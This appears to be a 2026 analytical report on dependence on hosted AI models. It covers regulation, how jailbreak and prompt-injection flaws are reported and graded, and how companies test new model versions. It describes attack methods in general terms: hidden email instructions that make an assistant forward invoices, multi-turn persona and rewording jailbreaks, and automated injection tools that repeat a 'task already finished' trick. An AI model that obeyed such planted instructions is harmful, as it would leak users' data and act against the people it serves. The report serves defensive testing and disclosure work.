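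The US government was the obvious common cause of the disruptions at Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 26 June it released the model only to a short list of approved partners. A company that had lost Fable 5 and wanted to replace it with GPT-5.6 would probably have had to wait. OpenAI's older models were unaffected, so the two suppliers never failed together. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that his role was to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. If the government does this for every leading American model, two American suppliers share a source of delay that neither controls.

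Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every company. It was defending its own product, but its tests support the argument by showing that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. A rule based on that ability would also have removed the models that customers fell back to. Those models stayed available because the order named only Fable and Mythos. Anthropic and several partners have since published a framework for grading the severity of such jailbreaks, which could make government reactions easier to predict.

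The same attack methods may also work against models from different suppliers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, while the other two resisted. In the Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, even attacks that transfer well between models succeed far more often against GPT-5.6 Luna than against Claude Opus 5. A second supplier's model may therefore resist an attack that defeats the first, but a company can find out only by testing both.

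A second supplier can increase the risk of a leak because data can escape through either service, even though an outage harms the company only if both fail. If each supplier independently has a 2% monthly chance of a serious leak and both handle live data, the chance of at least one leak in a month is 1 − 0.98², or nearly 4%. A standby service that receives no company data until it is needed avoids most of this extra risk.

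### How concentrated the market is

A few suppliers appear to dominate the market. In a survey of AI in British finance published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three model providers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all those named, and the top three cloud providers for 73%. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what companies spent on access to language models.

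Neither figure is ideal, because the British survey is old and covers all kinds of AI, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which came first in its estimate. Market share also doesn't measure dependence. A bank that spends most of its AI budget on one model to summarise meetings could lose it without much trouble, while another might spend little on a model from the same supplier but rely on it to screen every payment.

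A company that only counts its direct suppliers can also miss its dependence on a single model provider. It might buy a customer-service tool, a coding assistant and a document system from three vendors, all of which run Claude. Its accounts would show three suppliers and no contract with Anthropic. An inventory that records the model behind each product would reveal the dependence.

### What financial regulators ask

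Banks have faced this problem with cloud computing for years, and financial regulators have written more extensive rules for it than most other regulators have. The rules don't apply to an ordinary manufacturer or retailer, but any company could ask the questions in them.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services, a category broad enough that it almost certainly includes hosted models. Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, the firm must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and how much it already depends on that supplier or closely connected ones. It must also look at subcontractors, which might reveal that two of its vendors run the same model. For critical or important functions, it also needs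 a tested exit plan.

DORA also lets the EU's financial supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical to the whole sector. They consider how widely financial firms rely on it, how serious its failure would be and how easily firms could replace it. They can then inspect the supplier, demand information from it and make recommendations. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors update the list every year, so this may have changed.

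A bank that used Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud would still have lost the model, even though Amazon is a designated supplier under DORA. Supervision of Amazon's European cloud business can improve its data centres and its handling of incidents, but it gives European officials no say over an American export order. The exit plan that DORA requires would have helped, because it has to work whatever the reason for the loss.

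Britain's regime for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The supplier must then map what its services depend on, test how it would cope with severe disruption and report major incidents to regulators and customers. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the government for not yet designating any suppliers and urged it to include major AI and cloud providers. The Treasury makes designations by public regulation, so companies can check whether it has since designated a model provider.

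The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, can't impose rules. Its 2023 toolkit on outside suppliers encourages banks to identify the services they can't do without, and regulators to look for suppliers the whole system depends on. Its 2024 report on AI listed reliance on a small number of suppliers among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. In 2025 the Board found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. Until regulators collect better data, nobody can put reliable numbers into the calculations above for a real banking system.

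### Whether shared providers are safer anyway

The case for depending on a large provider is that it defends its systems better than most customers could. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. It trained a classifier against the reported jailbreak in about two weeks and applied it to everyone, and it is setting up a team to watch for new jailbreak reports around the clock. Many companies that run AI software themselves fall behind on security fixes, as happened with the LiteLLM gateway.

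If the provider is that much better, the benefit can outweigh the danger of failing together. Suppose 100 companies running their own systems each have an independent 2% chance of failure in a month, and moving to one provider gives them a single shared chance of 0.5%. The average number of failures falls from two a month to one every two months. Each company is a quarter as likely to fail, so any of them would be right to move. But all 100 would now fail together about once every 17 years, which would almost never have happened before. A regulator might reasonably prefer the old arrangement if the economy can cope with two failures a month but not with 100 at once.

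The argument also applies only to failures that good security can prevent. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model, but customers still lost access because the government objected to a remaining weakness. A small company can sensibly trust Anthropic to defend the model better than the company could, and still keep a tested alternative for work that must not be interrupted.

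## How flaws in hosted models are reported and recorded

A company that relies on its provider to defend a model still needs to know when a defence has failed. Ordinary software has a reporting system, built over decades, through which companies that run a program learn of flaws that others have found. Only parts of such a system exist for hosted models, so a deployer may never learn of a serious weakness in its product, even when the provider and several researchers already know about it.

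### From discovery to the deployer's desk

Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw usually reports it privately to the program's maker. They can also report it to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave say has accepted reports and arranged repairs among affected vendors since 1988. The finder keeps quiet for an agreed period, typically a few months, while the maker writes a patch. The flaw gets a CVE number, and the public record under that number lists the affected versions. The deployer's scanning software compares these records with the programs it finds installed. For example, a developer using the LiteLLM gateway could learn from an alert that CVE-2026-42271 affects versions before 1.83.7, and would know to install that version or a later one.

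Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text in a supplier's email can make a hosted model forward invoices to a stranger. The attack works in three companies' assistants, all built on that model.

| Step | Ordinary software | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The maker or CERT/CC accepts it | Depends on the provider and the kind of flaw |
| Embargo | Usually ends after a few months | May have no end date |
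| CVE number | Usual | Depends largely on the vendor |
| Repair | A patch that the deployer installs | A change on the provider's servers, sometimes unannounced |
| Affected and fixed versions | Listed in the CVE record | Often missing, and hard to define |
| Alert to the deployer | A scanner matches the record to installed software | Missing, because the deployer has no installed model to scan |

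The researcher may not know where to send the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Researchers had repeatedly asked where to report a flaw that affected several developers. Often the answer was to fill in several forms, each with different questions. The number of fields ranged from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

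Most of the forms either had a field only for the model's name or left further details to an open text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website, the API or another company's product. In August 2026, a report that gave only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" could have referred to either of two models.

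### Which providers accept jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both authors find jailbreaks themselves, so they know the process well but describe it from the finder's perspective. The providers' own policies mostly support their claim.

Anthropic has three routes for reporting jailbreaks. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats, but researchers must apply to join. A newer programme covers jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit to it, but reports are unpaid. The third route is an email address given in the May 2026 policy for Anthropic's public bug bounty, which excludes jailbreaks from the bounty itself.

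Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to safely report a biological jailbreak. But their concern about safety is reasonable. The public bounty promises an acknowledgement within three business days and no legal action against researchers who follow its rules. The policy doesn't make clear whether either promise covers a jailbreak sent to the separate address.

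In July, OpenAI turned its bounty for biological jailbreaks into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Its public safety bounty, launched in March, excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent (OpenAI, 2026). These injections must be reproducible at least half the time.

That threshold keeps out reports that nobody can confirm, but it also excludes attacks that would do real damage. An email that hijacks one agent in ten would fail the test, but an attacker who sent it to 1,000 companies would succeed at about 100 of them. Chance also affects results near the threshold, since an attack with a true success rate of 40% would succeed at least five times in ten trials about 37% of the time.

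The invoice flaw might also fall outside OpenAI's programme because the programme covers OpenAI's own products, such as its browser and ChatGPT's agent. If the injection works only in assistants that other companies built on the model, the researcher may have to approach each company separately, and many won't have a programme.

Whether Google's bug bounty program accepts a prompt attack depends on what the attack does. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injection among the accepted vulnerabilities. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them, but sends violations of its content rules elsewhere, which helps explain the difference. An injection that steals invoices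 could therefore qualify, but a prompt that makes Gemini write something dangerous would not.

Google wants people to report content problems through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that the buttons record details Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour, such as the model version and the user's context. Google also says that content problems don't suit a disclosure programme because they need long-term work across disciplines, including safety training for the whole model.

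The first reason is a good one, because Longpre and colleagues found that most forms leave out the version. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools, they found no way to describe the method behind a jailbreak and got no acknowledgement. They also dispute that repairs must take long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides may be right about different repairs. Anthropic trained a filter against the reported Fable 5 jailbreak in about two weeks, but a filter doesn't remove the weakness from the model.

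According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

### What finders may publish, and who grades their reports

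Researchers who join Anthropic's biological programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. They also can't describe the safeguards or the test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had an agreement that covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. The programme that replaced it also requires an agreement, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't repeat the terms.

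Anthropic says its agreement protects the programme's confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is necessary before a repair, because criminals could use a published jailbreak, but they object to these agreements continuing afterwards. They also find it unclear whether a researcher may tell OpenAI about a jailbreak first reported to Anthropic, even if it works on both companies' models.

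Anthropic's other disclosure rules are more open. Under its programme for hacking jailbreaks, researchers sign no agreement, can publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and may alert other vendors. Its general responsible disclosure policy also asks researchers to report a shared vulnerability to each affected organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure after the government's order against Fable 5. The type of harm could also explain it, since a company can patch software after attackers learn of a flaw, but nobody can withdraw instructions for a biological weapon once they are out.

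Even under the more open rules, deployers have to wait to learn about flaws. In its public bounty program, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell any third party, including a bank that uses Claude, about a vulnerability until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. Ordinary embargoes also delay disclosure, but they normally end with a public notice that the bank can read.

The providers also decide how serious each report is. Anthropic pays for biological jailbreaks according to an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company has reason to play down a successful attack on safeguards it has advertised. OpenAI did tell researchers that its full reward for GPT-5.5 required a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. Researchers did not know how OpenAI would value a partial success.

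Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also keep companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence of this, and reports could also go unacknowledged because safety teams are overworked.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

Vendors that take part in the CVE system can assign numbers to flaws in their own products. CERT/CC can assign them too, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains.

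In the cases so far, whether a flaw received a CVE number depended less on the type of flaw than on who handled it. LiteLLM is a program that companies install, so its flaw fitted the CVE system easily. Microsoft assigned CVE numbers to EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch even though customers had nothing to install, while Radware's accounts of the ChatGPT leaks list no CVE number. A company that searched CVE records for its AI suppliers would therefore find Microsoft's leaks and could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had none.

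All of these flaws involved software around a model. A decline in the model's own resistance to attack is harder to fit into a CVE record. Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Opus 4.8 resisted prompt injection less well than Opus 4.7. A vulnerability scanner would not pick up that report, though a careful reader could find it.

Of the eight major AI incidents OWASP counted for early 2026, only one had a CVE number. Eight incidents are too few for a reliable percentage, and some incidents wouldn't qualify for a CVE number in ordinary software either, for example if an attacker used a stolen password. Still, a security team that monitors only CVE records would have missed most of the incidents on OWASP's list.

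### Why the version fields are hard to fill in

Suppose the email that steals invoices works in 60% of attempts on a provider's spring model, 8% on its summer model and 25% on its autumn model. Whether the provider has fixed the flaw depends on how high the success rate must be for a version to count as affected.

| A version is affected if the attack works at least | Spring (60%) | Summer (8%) | Autumn (25%) | What the record would show |
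|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | Affected | Fixed | Fixed | Repaired in summer |
| 10% of the time | Affected | Fixed | Affected | A regression in autumn |
| 5% of the time | Affected | Affected | Affected | Never repaired |

The same measurements support three different histories of the flaw, depending on the threshold for calling it repaired. If the record used the 50% threshold from OpenAI's bounty, it would list the autumn model as repaired. But an attacker who sent that model ten such emails would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A provider also cannot prove that the rate has reached zero, because a reworded email might succeed where the tested one failed.

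Naming the affected version is also difficult, because an attack's success rate depends on the model, the extended-thinking setting, the system prompt, the tools and the provider's filters. A useful record would have to list all of these, with a success rate for each combination, and would become outdated when the provider changed a filter.

A regression can therefore leave no public trace. Suppose one researcher reports the invoice flaw in spring and signs a non-disclosure agreement. The provider suppresses the attack in its summer model without announcing the change. In autumn the attack works again, and a second researcher reports it as a new flaw. The provider may recognise the attack from its files, but the second researcher has no earlier record to compare it with, the first can't say that it was supposed to be fixed, and deployers see neither report.

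Bounty rules can hide related flaws in a similar way. Anthropic pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. In May 2026 it also warned that it would probably close new reports of ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates, because it was working on a broader repair. The policy makes sense because repairing the cause is better than blocking each variant. But it gives researchers less reason to report variants, which reveal when a fix is incomplete, if those reports earn them nothing.

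Providers may learn about returning flaws from one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an agreement to share information about jailbreaks among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They ask these companies to publish how much they use the agreement. Most deployers are not members of the forum, so the agreement does not cover them.

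### A scale for jailbreak severity

In July 2026, with Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which grades jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's grade comes from adding its scores on four factors.

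| Factor | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | It gives them nothing new | Its output matches an expert's or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into a real attack | It takes effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
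| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of it | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, grading stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum grade, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the provider has no quick fix, if the jailbreak can be combined with others, or if it has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

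Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Grading a jailbreak against what other tools can already do makes sense for measuring current danger, but it makes the scale a poor record of whether a repair has lasted. A jailbreak that a provider suppressed in 2026 and that returned in 2027 could get a lower grade the second time only because other tools had gained similar capabilities. Secrecy also lowers the discoverability score, so a jailbreak covered by a non-disclosure agreement may get a lower grade than an identical one posted on social media.

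In the argument over Fable 5, Anthropic found in tests that other models could produce everything the reported jailbreak did, which suggests a capability gain of zero and a grade of CJS-0. The government evidently took the danger far more seriously. A shared scale wouldn't have settled the argument, but it would have shown that the two sides disagreed about capability gain, which an independent tester could have checked.

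The scale is less useful to deployers because it measures how much a jailbreak helps someone attack other systems. It has no obvious way to rate a prompt injection that makes an email assistant leak its own user's invoices, for which CVSS is still a closer fit.

Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies developing the scale with Anthropic, but their involvement does not mean that they use it. The graded examples that Anthropic published are hypothetical or historical, and in August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still urging other leading developers to join.

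### One report for every affected company

The second proposal, FLARE-AI, addresses where reports go. It is a free, open-source reporting tool that grew out of the survey by Longpre and colleagues. It accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material can be a crime.

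FLARE-AI selects questions based on the reporter's earlier answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read, and suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive it. The reporter chooses where to send the report or just downloads it. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so that there is no central store of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal.

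CERT/CC is the most useful recipient for deployers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, coordinate with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build the model into their own products). They can also assign a CVE number and publish a notice.

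In the invoice case, the researcher could file one report, and CERT/CC could alert the model's provider and the three companies whose assistants failed. Finding the other companies that use the model would be harder because CERT/CC can't see the provider's customer list. A public notice may be the only way to reach them, and it will help only those that know which model their products use.

FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it on 1 July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't commit their companies to act on the reports they receive. Security researchers helped improve the form by using early versions to report flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured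 whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Serious findings that stay open

A deployer may leave a flaw unfixed even after learning of it. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* reports figures from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. In 2026, Cobalt's clients had resolved only 38.4% of the serious findings from tests of AI applications. That rate had nearly doubled in a year but was still the lowest for any type of system Cobalt tracks, by more than ten percentage points.

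AI tests also produced more serious findings. About one in three AI findings was high-risk, compared with about one in eight for other systems.

Cobalt gives three reasons for the low resolution rate. Few employees understand both security and AI, most AI projects are too new to have mature security processes, and clients often depend on the vendor to repair flaws in the model. The third reason fits the Copilot and ChatGPT cases, where customers could only wait for Microsoft or OpenAI. But the published figures don't show how many open findings were waiting for a vendor and how many the client could have repaired itself.

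Cobalt benefits if companies believe that AI applications need more testing, and its data cover only organisations that bought tests. Those organisations may care more about security than most, or they may have ordered a test because they already suspected a problem, so the rate at other organisations could be higher or lower. A finding can also count as open even if the client has reduced the danger in another way, for instance by removing the assistant's permission to send email.

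## Testing a new model version before it goes live

Companies have no reliable public record of when a hosted model becomes easier to attack, so they have to test each new version themselves before switching. A quick test can easily give the wrong answer, because real attackers may be more persistent than the testers, or the test may include too few attacks to distinguish a real decline in the model's resistance from chance.

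### Single prompts and persistent attackers

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the networking and security company Cisco, shows how much the type of test matters. The study covered 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and used two tests. In the single-turn test, each attack was a single prompt, and each model received 2,006 prompts, for a total of 30,090. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt during a conversation, for example by adopting a persona, rewording a refused request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. This test included 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations.

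| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeed | Multi-turn attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.0% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but it fails more than twice as often against a persistent attacker. A company that tested them only on single prompts would miss most of the difference.

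Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Conley and Chang found no such effect in any benchmark or model card they reviewed, though Anthropic's system cards compare some results with and without extended thinking. A company therefore has to test with the reasoning setting it will use.

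The Nova 2 Lite result suggests that comparing models within one column is safer than comparing the two columns. An attacker in a conversation could open with a single prompt that works, so persistence alone can't make attacks less successful. The two tests probably used attacks of different difficulty. If so, the gap between their results doesn't measure only the effect of persistence.

The study tested models without the system prompts and filters that a product adds. SC Media describes the attacks as prompt injections, but they also included jailbreaks. The attacker always addressed the model directly, so an email assistant needs separate tests with instructions planted in the mail it reads. Cisco (2026) promotes its own automated attack-testing framework to businesses, so it benefits if they decide that published scores aren't enough.

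### Cisco's two thresholds

Conley and Chang want providers to publish multi-turn success rates for each attack strategy with every release. They also propose two thresholds for holding a model back. Under the first, a company would hold a new release for review if the attack success rate rose by more than three percentage points for any of the three prompt techniques or three content types that succeed most often. In Cisco's tests, the most successful technique was Imposter AI, at 37.5%, and the most successful content type was hate speech, at 27.5%.

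Under the second threshold, someone would review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models exceeded it.

The 15-point rule can help show which models need a closer look, but it measures the gap between a model's two test results rather than how dangerous the model is. A model that failed 60% of both tests would pass. The rule would flag Nova 2 Lite for review, even though it has the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. It would not flag Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate rises from 3.6% to 16.2% in the multi-turn test. A company that is upgrading would do better to set a limit for each rate and another for how much each may rise from the old version to the new one.

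The three-point rule rightly tests whether the new version is worse than the old one, but a company should apply it to the attacks that could hurt its own product. Cisco's list of content types includes profanity, but an agent that pays invoices needs a limit on unauthorised payments.

Conley and Chang chose a threshold of three points because it exceeds the widest margin of error among their single-turn results, ±2.11 points. That margin applies to one model's overall rate across 2,006 prompts. The margin for the difference between two such rates is √2 times as wide, or 2.98 points, so the threshold only just exceeds it. Each technique is tested with far fewer prompts. If a technique had 100 prompts per version and a success rate of 37.5%, an unchanged model would appear to get worse by more than three points about 30% of the time, assuming the results are independent.

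### How many tests a three-point rule needs

If p₁ is the attack success rate for the old version and p₂ the rate for the new one, the number of independent trials needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (its power). For a rise from 3% to 6%, the part in square brackets is 0.0291 + 0.0564 = 0.0855. Dividing by 0.03² gives 95, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 745.

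| Rise in attack success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1% | about 4,700 |
| 3% to 6% | about 745 |
| 20% to 23% | about 2,940 |
| 20% to 30% | about 290 |
| 6% to 29% | about 40 |

The last row matches the change Promptfoo's customer saw after moving to GPT-4.1. A small company can detect a decline that large with a few dozen tests, but would need thousands to detect a three-point rise from 20%.

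The company has to set its alarm threshold below three points, because when the true rise is exactly three, the measured rise will exceed three only about half the time, however many trials the company runs. With the trial numbers above, a threshold of about 2.1 points would catch a three-point rise 80% of the time.

The trials also have to be independent, so running 50 attacks 15 times each isn't equivalent to running 750 different attacks. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, explains that treating repeated samples as independent understates the uncertainty. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using ten times as many questions would have reduced it to about 4.2.

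Running the same attacks on both versions lets a company detect a difference with fewer attacks. Suppose a company tries 500 attacks on each version, and 100 succeed against the old one and 115 against the new one. If these were separate sets of attacks, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. But suppose the attacks were the same and 90 of them succeeded against both versions, so 10 worked only on the old version and 25 only on the new one. If the versions were equally resistant, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing typically made comparisons 2.15 times more efficient, which would cut 745 trials to about 350. That figure comes from 40 pairs of models on a general benchmark, so the reduction may differ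 for attack tests.

Every extra check makes a false alarm more likely. With six independent checks at the 5% level, an unchanged model would fail at least one about 26% of the time. *evalci* includes standard corrections for this, but they require stronger evidence before a check fails, so the company needs more trials to keep the same statistical power.

Even if no attack succeeds in testing, the new version may still be vulnerable. If attacks succeed at a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 tests with no successful attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the tests are representative of what the product will face, but a real attacker will look for attacks that the tests missed.

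### Thousands of copies of one attack

A test set can contain thousands of attacks that use only a few techniques. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a November study that found this problem in automated attack tools. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two such tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

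He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tried three new attack methods on both copies. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks against the method that worked best against it, while the other failed in 11. They repeated the comparison with a second training method and a second model.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
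|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying correct actions | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 15.0% | 12.5% |

In three of the four comparisons, training on more attacks left the agent easier to hijack than training on fewer. These comparisons don't include an untrained agent, so they don't show whether training on more attacks was worse than no training. The pattern is also weaker than it looks, because two of the three differences amount to one or two tasks out of 40. Even the third, 19 tasks against 11, would fall short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance if the two sets of tasks were independent.

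The suggested explanation is convincing, though. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by repeating the trick on other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but they measure only differences in wording. Zorz reports that RL-Hammer's developers saw the tool pass this check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

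He and colleagues also built a tool that rewards new techniques. Its collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest of the three, at 8,299 attacks, but training on it by reinforcement learning reduced the worst result to 20%, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. They caution that they haven't shown that lack of variety is the only cause, or checked their automated measure of variety against human judgement.

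The study is about training, but duplicates distort tests too. Suppose 700 of a company's 750 stored attacks are rewordings of one trick, and the other 50 are split evenly among five other techniques. A new model resists all 700 but fails against 20 of the 50. Its overall attack success rate is 2.7%, which looks good, but attacks using the other five techniques succeed 40% of the time.

Duplicates also make the sample smaller than it looks. If n attacks come in groups of m rewordings, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then

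effective number of attacks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the 750 attacks fall into 50 groups of 15, and results within each group have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 94 independent attacks. Software that deletes similar text won't fix this, because two injections can use the same trick with almost no words in common. A person or another model has to identify the technique behind each attack so that the company can report a separate result for each one.

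### An upgrade step by step

Before testing, a company needs to decide what would stop the upgrade. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend writing measurable rules for each type of risk and blocking any new version that breaks one. In their example, a coding assistant's database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, its structured output must always be valid, and its code must have no security violations. With separate rules, good results in one area can't hide bad results in another. Their trial was very small, with 25 prompts run three to five times each, and they say they chose its thresholds by intuition.

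The maker of an email assistant could then proceed as follows.

1. It replays stored attacks, including every one that has worked on its product before. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of past failures and core tasks, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the retrieval system changes.

2. It creates new attacks that adapt to the new version's replies. In *PISmith* (2026), none of the fixed attacks worked on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, but the adaptive tool reached a 95% success rate. Some of that gap may come from extra attempts, since the paper reports the tool's results for both one and ten.

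3. It tests the whole product with its own system prompt, filters and tools. Testers plant attacks in emails, attachments and calendar entries, and connect the assistant to a dummy mail server that records messages without sending them. They also check ordinary tasks, because a model that refuses everything would resist every attack. One of the models that He and colleagues trained to resist injections completed only 15% of its normal tasks, down from 40%.

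4. It runs the old and new versions side by side on the same tests and settings, changing only the model name. If it also needs a new system prompt, it tests that change separately.

5. It releases the new version to a small group of users, perhaps without permission to send mail at first. Real attacks are too rare for this to measure resistance. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection, a trial that handles 20,000 emails will meet about two. The trial is better at revealing broken features and actions that nobody asked for, though the company can also plant harmless test injections in it.

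6. It keeps monitoring after the full release. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises recording the model identifier with every decision, which lets investigators find out later which version sent a message. Regular reruns of the stored attacks can catch changes in the provider's safeguards that pinning doesn't prevent.

7. It rolls back if the new version breaks a rule, as long as the provider still offers the old snapshot.

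Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, show why the side-by-side comparison should look at individual tests. They gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, 50 times each. GPT-5.5 had higher average scores than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks, but it did reliably worse on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions in each. The benchmarks tested ability rather than security, but an average attack success rate could hide similar declines. For example, a new version might resist fake system messages better but fake invoices less well.

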